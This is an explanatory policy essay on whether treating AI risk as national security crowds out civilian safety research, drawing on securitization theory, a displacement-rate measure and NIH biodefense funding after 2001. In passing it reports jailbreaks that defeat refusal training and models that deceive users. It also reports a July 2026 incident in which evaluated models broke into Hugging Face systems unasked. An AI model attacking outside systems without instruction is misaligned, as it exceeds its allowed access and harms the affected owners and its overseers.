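# Does Treating AI Safety as National Security Crowd Out Civilian Safety Work?

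## Securitization, crowding out and how to test for it

Governments increasingly handle the risks of advanced AI as a matter of national security. They pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they involve defense and intelligence agencies in those tests. Civilian safety work is broader. It includes open research and testing, outside military and intelligence bodies, on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad behavior) and harms to users and the public. The dispute is over whether security work takes money, people and openness away from civilian work or adds to it.

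Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent reported. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The American counterpart has a similar brief. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the mandate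 published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Judging such a change requires knowing what the testers would have done otherwise and whether someone else picked up the work they dropped, and neither is easy to find out.

### The Copenhagen School's account

The term "securitization" comes from international relations. In the 1990s, scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute asked how an issue becomes a security issue. *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave the fullest answer. It argued that people securitize an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival and getting an audience to accept exceptional measures against it.

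Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the school, sets out the steps of securitization. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that some development threatens the existence of a referent object, something with a recognized claim to survive. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or a species. Taureck (2006), in *Securitization theory and securitization studies*, quotes the reasoning from the 1998 book that a community that fails to deal with such a threat may not survive, or may lose the freedom to run its own affairs, so no other question matters until it has dealt with the threat. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, either the public or a circle of officials, accepts it. Acceptance allows the actor to go beyond the ordinary rules with secrecy,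 special powers or force.

On this account, the size of a danger does not determine whether it becomes a security issue. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments treat road safety as an ordinary policy problem and have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance.

Claims about national survival are easy to find in AI policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, choices with several reasonable answers become "binary questions of national survival". OpenAI, Google and Amazon appealed to national security when the US government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the companies were the actors, the nation was the referent object and the administration was the audience. The measure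 was unusual because the argument served to fend off regulation, whereas in the classic cases securitization extends the powers of the state.

The theory's weak point is its account of the audience, the people who have to accept the claim. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field by Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka, reports wide agreement that the founders never made clear who the audience is or how an observer would know that it had accepted the claim. One scholar proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. The review also distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair went to war in Iraq in 2003 with a formal mandate from Parliament but without the moral support of the British public. The formal mandate matters more for a question about budgets, because legislatures approve them.

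There are also milder forms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded twenty-five American texts on AI and found two ways of talking in the government documents. One names an adversary and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. The other describes risks that officials must keep managing and justifies precautions within normal regulation. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. (Scientists' statements tended toward macrosecuritization, which presents the issue as a threat to humanity as a whole and not to one nation.)

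The renamed testing bodies seem closer to the milder form. The American mandate provides for voluntary agreements with companies and unclassified evaluations, and a British minister does not need emergency powers to rename an institute. It is therefore doubtful that either government's steps count as securitization under the strict 1998 definition. They could still crowd out civilian work, because a routine reallocation inside a ministry can reduce that work as much as an emergency decree can.

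### Wæver's preference and Floyd's reply

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver wanted as little securitization as possible, or "less security, more politics". The security label gives elites a special right to act, and the same elites decide when it applies, so they can use it to take control of an issue. He drew this lesson from Cold War Europe, where Eastern regimes treated almost any contact with Western society as a threat, and Western advocates of détente tried to get them to treat it as normal politics. He called moving an issue from emergency treatment back into ordinary politics "desecuritization".

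Wæver's discussion of the environment comes closest to the AI case. After 1989 security institutions took up environmental threats, partly, he thought, to stay relevant and provide jobs for their analysts. He gathered several objections to this, including that environmental damage is mostly unintentional, while security work traditionally presumes a deliberate opponent. Treating the environment as a security issue also encourages a centralized state response, which suits an invasion better than a diffuse problem, and draws attention away from a country's own contribution to the damage and toward threats from abroad. Much of this applies to AI. If a model deceives its users because of a flaw in its training, no foreign adversary is involved, and testers looking for one may find the flaw late.

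Rita Floyd, who wrote the 2006 article under the name Taureck, argued there that Wæver's preference is no part of his theory, which describes what security does and leaves open what it should do. She later took up the second question herself. Her theory of just securitization, which Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarizes, borrows from the tradition of just war. Five conditions govern the start:

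- There must be a real existential threat, and not only a persuasive claim of one.
- The thing under threat must deserve protection because it serves human needs.
- The actor must sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good must exceed the expected harm.
- Securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Further rules govern how securitization is carried out and when it ends. It must, among other things, do the least overall harm possible, and it must end once the threat is gone. Securitization is permissible if it meets the five conditions, and Floyd holds that it becomes a duty if ordinary politics has also already failed to deal with the threat.

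This is a serious answer to Wæver, though its conditions are hard to meet. Ian Loader, a criminologist who commented on the theory in the same symposium, agreed that critics of securitization usually assume an overreaction without showing one. He also quoted Floyd's admission that possibly no real case meets her conditions. Applying them requires facts about harms, including the loss of any civilian research that a security program displaces. On the benefit side, Floyd counts only the good that the actor named as the reason for acting, so incidental benefits to civilian science could not justify a security program under her theory.

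### Four channels

The theory predicts changes in rules and priorities, but it doesn't imply any particular effect on budgets. In the 1998 book, "resource allocations" are a mark of ordinary political issues, and securitization is the further step outside the established rules. Funding could then rise or fall. Wæver quoted Buzan's view that national security has enormous power to mobilize a society, and some climate scholars want to securitize the climate for that reason. But Wæver also cited work by Elizabeth Ferris on migration in Europe, where notions of security threat were "crowding out" the older view of immigration as a humanitarian or economic matter. Those were ways of thinking about a subject, and a way of thinking can lose influence even while funding for the work based on it grows.

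Here, a security program crowds out civilian safety work if there is less of that work than there would have been without the program, and crowds it in if there is more. Either can happen through money, people, openness or the choice of problems, and the effects through these four channels can differ.

Money is the easiest to follow, through appropriations, grant records and agency accounts, but it is also easy to misread. The same difficulty arises with US federal grants to the states. *Federal Grants* (1996), by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined whether states used the grants to supplement their own spending or to replace it. GAO's *Federal-Aid Highways* (2004) reported that increases in federal highway money had not produced matching increases in total US highway investment. Even when Congress reserved federal money for roads, states could move their own money elsewhere. A science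 ministry can likewise move its money away from AI tests once a defense budget starts to pay for them. The remedies GAO listed included requiring states to maintain their own spending over time.

Security funding could crowd out civilian AI safety work by raising researchers' wages. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data on the pay of scientific staff and found that government research spending raises their wages significantly, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. The number of scientists responds little to the extra money, so a good part of it goes to higher salaries rather than more research. Firms without federal support must also pay the higher wages, and they do less inventive work as a result. Goolsbee estimated that ignoring these effects overstates the benefits of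 research policy by 30 to 50%. He studied private research, so applying the result to civilian AI safety is an inference, but the mechanism requires only a scarce group of specialists whom both sides want to hire. If wages rise by 10%, a civilian budget of $130 million buys only as much work as about $118 million did before. Person-years are therefore a better measure of civilian work than spending, and records of where researchers move, and at what pay, help explain changes in that measure.

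Openness has no natural unit, but researchers can track the share of evaluations that a testing body publishes, the delay before publication, how much of its method it discloses, and how many of its jobs require a security clearance. A body might run twice as many tests as before but publish less for outside researchers to read.

The choice of problems is the clearest channel in the British announcement. An institute can keep its budget and staff, publish everything, and still stop testing for bias. Researchers can measure this by sorting evaluations, grants and job advertisements from before and after the change by subject. Sorting speeches and strategy papers, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do, takes less work but only measures how officials talk.

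### The displacement rate

For money, and for person-years, a single ratio expresses the result:

displacement rate = (C* − C) / S

C is the observed civilian effort. C* is the counterfactual, or what civilian effort would have been without the security program. S is the security money, or the security staff if the unit is person-years. A rate of zero means the security money was wholly additive, with none of it diverted from civilian work. A rate of one means full displacement, with each security dollar reducing civilian work by a dollar. A negative rate means crowding in.

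A hypothetical country spends $100 million a year on civilian AI safety work and has firm plans to spend $130 million next year. The government then starts a $60 million security program, all of it for closed work. Civilian spending rises 12%, to $112 million, but without the program it would have been $130 million. Dividing the $18 million shortfall by $60 million gives a displacement rate of 0.3, meaning civilian work lost 30 cents for each dollar of security spending even though its budget grew.

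The same country could have ended up elsewhere:

| Civilian spending after the program starts | Displacement rate | Civilian share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| $139 million | −0.15 | 70% |
| $130 million | 0 | 68% |
| $112 million | 0.3 | 65% |
| $70 million | 1 | 54% |

People often mistake a falling share for a falling amount, and the right-hand column shows the difference. Civilian work had 100% of the spending before the program, so its share falls in every row. It falls by about a third even in the top two rows, where civilian spending stayed the same or rose.

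A dual-use program, which serves both security and civilian purposes, complicates the calculation. If some of the $60 million had paid for open research at universities, it would count toward C, because the definition of civilian work depends on how people do the work, not on who pays for it. A security program that spent its whole budget this way and displaced no other civilian work would have a rate of minus one.

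The answer depends on C*, which nobody observes. If the treasury would have cut the planned $130 million to $112 million anyway, the rate in the example is zero. Analysts can estimate C* by extending the earlier trend, using budget plans from before the program, or comparing with a similar agency or country that had no such program. Each method has weaknesses (agencies often request more than they expect to get, for example), and agreement among several methods is better evidence than a precise estimate from one. Checking the size of S also helps. If the security program had cost only $6 million, the same $18 million shortfall would give a rate of 3, and a rate that high would be a reason to suspect that something else cut the civilian budget.

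Relabeled work distorts the count in both directions. Ten days after the British renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other initiatives, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. If so, the institute's withdrawal does not by itself mean a national loss. But Kyle gave no budgets, so the letter does not show that these initiatives grew to fill the gap. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that its focus had been on security from the start. To the extent that he was right, some work now labeled as security is old, and counting it as new money will make S too large and the displacement rate too small.

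The American case shows how easily one can blame security framing for a cut with another cause. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (it has since been renamed again), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* also directed the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An administration with those views might well have dropped research on bias and misinformation even if nobody had mentioned weapons. Suppose that a new government in the invented country would have cut civilian spending from $100 million to $80 million anyway, and that the security program begins the same week. Civilian work loses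 a fifth of its budget, but the displacement rate is zero. One could tell the two causes apart by checking whether agencies that received no security money lost the same kind of work.

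## The argument over treating AI risk as a national security matter

Neither side in this argument says much about research budgets. Advocates of a larger security role talk about espionage, command and war, while critics talk about safety standards, regulation and cooperation between rival states. But each position implies a prediction about civilian safety work that can be checked against later cases.

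### The case for a government project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for treating AI as a national security matter. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site, the leading labs merged more or less voluntarily, and Congress paying trillions of dollars for chips and power. The labs could stay private and might work as contractors, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build weapons for the Defense Department.

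Aschenbrenner insists that this is mainly a forecast, but he also defends the project as the least bad option. He thinks superintelligence will probably have made the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months could decide a war. He argues that private companies could not protect such a system from a determined foreign intelligence service. Keeping spies away from a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work in sealed rooms, and physical defense of the data centers. He thinks this point alone is nearly enough to justify the project. He also objects to leaving the most powerful weapon in the world to a chief executive. He argues that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for centuries, while the labs' special governance structures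 "collapsed the first time they were tested".

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety matters most for civilian work. He argues that commercial competition could push every lab to race through the most dangerous period, and he doubts that regulation could keep up. He expects managing that period to be "more like fighting a war" than like years of careful evaluation. He imagines officials with ambiguous alignment measurements deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. In his view, a government with a secure lead could accept the delay. He admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at this, but he is confident that start-ups would be worse.

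Civilian uses come later in his account, as nuclear power came after the bomb and Boeing's 707 airliner came after its bombers. He is in effect predicting delayed crowding in, but of commercial products. Safety research cannot wait that long, because on his timetable findings that arrive after the emergency would be too late. He also dismisses several civilian proposals, including safety standards and publicly funded computing for academics, as a "category error".

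Others rest the case almost entirely on espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the leading US labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). It also cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in every field. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quoted Aschenbrenner's warning that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but a successful theft may stay secret, so the passing of the deadline does little to show whether he was right.

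Even on security grounds, the case for a centralized project depends on how well the government runs it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which takes no position on whether to centralize, warns that an incautious or poorly secured project could damage national security more than the status quo does.

### What security professionals worry about

If security agencies took charge of AI safety, their staff's priorities would shape the work. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed such people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 answered more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% were serving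 or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. This convenience sample probably overrepresents people who already cared about AI risk.

Asked for the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Weaknesses in the cybersecurity of AI systems and the gradual surrender of human agency to AI each got 39%. The ranking doesn't mean that respondents thought loss of control unlikely. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. (The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), turns this into 33% of respondents expecting loss of control, which is a different finding.)

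The survey's most quoted number, 61%, also needs care because it is based on only 56 people. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how high a risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 34 (61%) put the risk at or above their own limit. Those 34 people are fewer than a third of the full sample. Twenty-five of them put the risk above their limit, and nine put it in the same range.

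The written answers raise a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. Respondents complained that the government lacks technical expertise, can't test AI systems independently and relies on the companies it ought to be checking. Several preferred sharing information with industry to a "Manhattan Project" model, which they thought would deepen the dependence on a few firms. Yet respondents rated testing and evaluation the most effective protection against catastrophic risk. Security agencies may well have the money, secure buildings and legal authority, but on this evidence they don't yet have the testers. To get them quickly, they would have to hire from the small group that already does this work in companies, universities and civilian institutes, and so would run into the wage problem Goolsbee found in defense research.

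### Safety and security as technical terms

A security agenda can also miss problems because of what its staff look for. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual distinction between the two fields. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, typically through accidents and design faults, while security work protects the system itself from people who want to exploit or damage it.

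Safety and security engineers estimate risk differently. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so safety engineers can estimate probabilities by counting failures in a large dataset. Attackers look for the weakest point and adapt once someone fixes it, so security engineers plan for the worst case. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. A service that handles ten million ordinary requests a day will see about ten failures, which its operators might accept, but an attacker who learns which request triggers a failure can cause one every time.

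AI safety and security overlap because a security breach often leads to a safety failure. Training language models to refuse dangerous requests reduces accidental harm, but Qi and colleagues note that users can get around this training with "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat the refusals. A model's safeguards therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker unless someone has tested them as an attacker would. Advocates of security involvement are right that this testing is needed, and it also benefits civilian researchers.

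Government use of the word "security" adds a complication. When officials worry about a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen, they want to protect the public from the user, and the model may be working exactly as built. Tests for this kind of misuse cover only part of the field:

| Problem | Human adversary? | Would misuse tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a user design a biological weapon | Yes, the user | Yes |
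| An outsider corrupts a model's training data | Yes | Not usually, since this calls for tests of the system's own defenses |
| A badly specified goal produces behavior that nobody intended | No | No |
| A model fails in conditions unlike those of its training | No | No |
| A model gives biased or misleading answers to ordinary users | Usually not | No |
| A model attacks outside computers during a test, without instructions to do so | No | Partly, since they measure its hacking ability |

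The situation in the last row has now happened. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this and similar incidents that summer, and contrast a "confused" model chasing a benchmark score with a model directed by a real adversary. The break-in was a security incident for Hugging Face, but the models' own behavior caused it, which makes it an alignment problem too. A tester who asked only what a malicious user could do with the models would have learned how well they hack, but little about whether they would hack unasked.

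Funders have made the same division. Qi and colleagues point out that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, left research on defending systems against adversaries out of its program on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such research through its own program. If money moved from the NSF to DARPA, total spending on "AI risk" might look unchanged while research on accidents shrank.

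### Weaker standards and blocked rules

Aschenbrenner expects security institutions to bring seriousness to decisions about risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) expect the reverse in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Their argument depends on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. American regulators, elected politicians and experts settled such limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk.

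AI has no agreed risk thresholds, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have filled the gap themselves. The developers cite a race with China as a reason to adopt AI quickly. They also borrow terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering but use them loosely, so a system can appear to meet a standard it hasn't met. Military buyers then accept systems that older rules would have excluded. Military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, so the weaker standards may spread to infrastructure that everyone uses.

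The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, plainly states the trade that Khlaaf and Myers West fear, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The security professionals in the survey were more cautious as a group. Of these respondents, 32% leaned toward safety over speed, 29% leaned toward speed, and 38% wanted a balance. They also disagreed about how much catastrophic risk society should accept, with 35% putting the limit below 1%, 12% putting it at 20% or more, and 24% too uncertain to give one.

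The spread from military to civilian standards is less certain. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that the influence can run both ways, so a strict civilian standard might also raise the military one. They also blame AI safety organizations as well as companies for loosening the old rules, and they think speculation about existential risk has helped the companies loosen them. They are therefore not simply defending the civilian research at issue here, and they might welcome a security program that displaced some alignment research but enforced traditional engineering standards.

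In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri makes a related complaint about legislation. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and he argues that it needs three assumptions, all of them false:

- A technical lead must last. The performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
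- Regulation must slow innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation.
- Going faster without rules must make the country safer. He expects more machine-made disinformation and cyberattacks soon, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

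The first point is central to the dispute with Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead long enough that the government can use part of it for safety work. If rivals catch up within months, there is little time for that. Aschenbrenner would reply that leads are short because the labs fail to protect their secrets, and that better security would lengthen them. The disagreement is therefore about why rivals catch up. Better security helps if the cause is theft, but much less if it is published research or independent discovery.

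The evidence for Abiri's claim that security talk blocks regulation is mixed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters warned of losing the race to China, but it never became law. Security concerns have also led to proposals for new rules. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Of the 42 respondents who answered their questions on cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI-related cyber risks. None of this protects ordinary users from a biased or deceptive model, but it is evidence that treating AI as a security matter doesn't always favor deregulation.

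### National survival and human survival

A 2023 study by the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten attempts at macrosecuritization, including the campaigns over atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. He found that in the major failures, the great powers had come to see the issue as a matter of national survival rather than as a common threat to humanity. The classic example is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons themselves. Sears counted the campaigns over the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

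Critics have used this thesis against Aschenbrenner, and they can cite his own text. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "America must lead" and rejects a simple pause. He acknowledges "very real safety risks", but only after calling for American leadership. On Sears's account, governments that accept these priorities will find it hard to agree on a moratorium or a joint international project, because restraint starts to look like surrender. They may also fail to notice when they are ahead. American officials in the late 1950s feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to race for a lead and then slow down once it has one, and the historical record gives little reason for confidence that it would slow down.

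The thesis has a logical weakness, however, because Sears defined a failure of macrosecuritization partly by states' failure to reduce the danger. Such failures therefore leave people in danger by definition, and the claim that needs proof is that talk of national security caused them. Rivalry between great powers could explain both the talk and the lack of cooperation. The successes were also easier in some respects, since the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had no great military value. The nuclear powers supported non-proliferation partly because it kept the bomb from their rivals, so measures that serve national survival can also serve human survival. Sears studied cooperation between states, so his findings bear on civilian research only indirectly. If governments stop treating AI as a shared danger, they have less reason to fund research that they would publish for everyone.

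### Leicht's doubts

Aschenbrenner and many of his critics assume that securitization is well under way. Leicht doubted this in early 2025 in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. On a scale from the Manhattan Project to the internet, he put AI much closer to the internet. Defense contracts for AI were a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and he saw no sign of the military hiring leading researchers or buying computing power on a large scale. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Leicht also saw no strong reason for the government to step in, because investors were already paying for progress, American labs were ahead, and the president's supporters in the technology industry wanted the state to keep out.

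He then asked why so many people predicted securitization anyway, and noticed that several of them stood to gain from it. Close ties to the government would protect the leading labs from new competitors, and defense technology firms would win contracts. Safety advocates might get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a consumer product. Researchers and think tanks who hear these predictions then recast their own work in security terms to avoid being left out, and money and policy follow. He summarized the mood as "Quick, rename the safety institute!" If he is right, some of the shift toward security begins as relabeling by people trying to protect work they already do, and the danger comes later, when officials start to take the new labels literally.

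Events have since moved some way toward the predictions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to give soldiers and intelligence analysts the newest models faster. But these measures concern how security agencies use AI, and private companies still develop the models. In early 2026, Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. That looks more like a dispute between a buyer and a supplier than Aschenbrenner's single chain of command. Leicht had allowed that an external shock could change the situation, and the incidents of July 2026 may turn out to be one.

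Leicht's account of the cause is harder to check than his account of the facts, because people who foresee a change and people who help bring it about make the same predictions. Timing can help distinguish them. If agencies changed their names and grant programs soon after influential essays and speeches, with no new threat in between, Leicht's explanation becomes more likely. If they did so only after a serious incident or a jump in what models could do, the forecasters probably foresaw the change rather than caused it.

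### Evidence against each side

Aschenbrenner's forecast fails if private companies are still in charge of frontier development at the end of 2028. His case for government control could fail even if the forecast comes true. Past security programs are the best guide. Those that brought in large sums but crowded out open research on the same danger would count against him, as would those whose secrecy kept outside scientists from finding mistakes. In AI, a serious accident would be telling evidence against him if testers focused on misuse had missed the problem and civilian researchers had the methods to find it. A government with a clear lead that refused to slow down for safety would also weaken his case.

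The history of research funding is a greater threat to the critics' case. If security agencies have repeatedly paid for open science that no civilian ministry would have funded, a general claim of crowding out is wrong, and the question becomes under what conditions it happens. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument would be weaker if defense agencies held AI systems to the same limits as other safety-critical equipment and rejected systems that did not meet them. Abiri's would be weaker if legislatures passed binding rules for security reasons and those rules also protected ordinary users. The strongest evidence against Sears would be a verified agreement between the United States and China, reached because each feared for its own survival.

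## Biodefense money at the US National Institutes of Health, 2001–2006

The best-documented dispute over crowding out comes from biology. Shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. The Bush administration responded with a large research program on vaccines, drugs and tests against biological weapons. It gave much of the money to a civilian agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Within NIH, the money went mainly to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which supports university research on bacteria, viruses and the immune system. In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists accused NIH of diverting money from ordinary microbiology to biodefense. NIAID denied this and published its accounts, so anyone can check both sides' figures.

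Russo reported in *Governing the 'Dark Side of Science'* that NIAID would fund its first initiatives, announced on December 6, 2001, by reallocating $81.6 million rather than with new money. The administration later proposed spending $5.2 billion over three years on bioterrorism research through NIH, and some scientists were uneasy about it, according to Miller in *Bioterrorism Research*. Stanley Falkow, a Stanford microbiologist who later signed the protest, complained to Miller of a lack of coordination. From February 2002, NIAID convened expert panels to set priorities. The panels put the gravest threats, such as smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague, in Category A, and agents that are harder to spread or less likely to cause mass harm in Categories B and C.

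### The budget for other work

NIAID answered its critics in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), which includes these budgets in millions of dollars. The years are US fiscal years, which start the previous October.

| Year | NIAID biodefense | NIAID other work | All NIH work outside biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 17,771 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 20,460 |
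| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 22,802 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 25,003 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 26,243 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 26,728 |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 2,695 | 26,865 |

The 2003 row leaves out $371 million for biodefense buildings. Adding it gives the $1.5 billion that both sides talked about.

NIAID's funding for work other than biodefense grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, while non-biodefense funding at the rest of NIH grew by 50%. If NIAID's other work had grown at the same rate as the rest of NIH, it would have received about $2,620 million in 2005, $26 million less than it did. Biodefense funding grew by $1,625 million over the same period, so the displacement rate is −0.02, effectively zero. Starting the comparison in 2002, just before the large sums arrived, gives a rate of −0.09, which is slightly more favorable to NIAID. On these figures, biodefense did not take money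 from the institute's other research.

That calculation assumes that the rest of NIH shows what would have happened without the program. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, made the stronger claim that the $1.5 billion was new and that other departments would have spent it on similar work if NIH had turned it down, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. NIAID named the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security as the alternatives, and warned that another agency might not have welcomed academic scientists. Fauci had an obvious interest in saying this, but other agencies were certainly seeking biodefense money. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* reports that the administration requested about $7.6 billion for civilian biodefense across the government in 2005, up from $414 million in 2001. NIAID's portion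 was roughly a fifth of the 2005 total.

Biodefense money may have displaced ordinary research money at NIH. Before the 2001 attacks, Congress had set out to double NIH's budget over five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Brief History of NIH Funding* (2013) shows the budget rising from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, or 1.98 times the starting figure. That total includes the $1.5 billion for biodefense, without which the budget would have reached only about 1.87 times its 1998 level. If Congress was determined to double the budget anyway, biodefense replaced ordinary research money that NIH would otherwise have received, and the displacement rate for NIH as a whole was close to one.

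Even then, the microbiologists would have lost little. NIAID's other work received about a tenth of NIH's spending outside biodefense, so its share of the missing $1.5 billion would have been about $150 million a year, a displacement rate of 0.1. Most of the loss would have fallen on people studying cancer, heart disease and the brain, who did not organize the protest. The budget tables cannot show whether Congress would have found the money without the anthrax attacks.

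The protest came after the doubling of NIH's budget ended in 2003, when the budget was growing more slowly than research prices. The House Appropriations Committee Democratic Staff's *President Bush and House Republicans Undermine Life Saving Health Research* (2006) is a partisan paper, but it takes its numbers from official budget documents. The success rate for NIH research grant applicants fell from about 30% at the end of the doubling to 22% by 2005. Under the spending bill then before the House, the cancer institute would have had 10.2% less purchasing power in 2007 than in 2003, the heart institute 9.9% less and the neurological institute 9.2% less. None of these institutes had a biodefense program on NIAID's scale. Microbiologists who found grants harder to win in 2005 were therefore at least partly affected by budget pressure across all of NIH.

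### The microbiologists' count

Altman, Bassler and colleagues made the complaint to NIH's director in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, published in the journal *Science*. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organized the letter, and 758 recipients of NIH grants and reviewers of grant applications signed it. Ross (2007) reported in *MISDIRECTION OF NATIONAL INSTITUTES OF HEALTH RESEARCH PRIORITIES* that Ebright said he had signed up a majority of the 1,143 scientists whom NIH funded to study the pathogenesis, physiology and genetics of bacteria and fungi. That is a large part of a scientific field, but the signers also stood to gain from a change of policy.

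The signatories counted NIAID grants in two periods, fiscal 1996 to 2000 and fiscal 2001 to January 2005. One category was model microbes, such as laboratory strains of *E. coli*, which biologists study to learn how cells work in general.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in number | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
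| Model microbes outside biodefense | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes outside biodefense | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The last column corrects an error that NIAID pointed out. The earlier period lasted five years and the later one only four years and four months, so comparing totals exaggerates any decline. Model-microbe grants fell from 98 a year to about 67, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell from about 125 a year to 105. These declines are smaller than the published ones but still substantial. The correction assumes that NIAID makes its awards evenly through the year.

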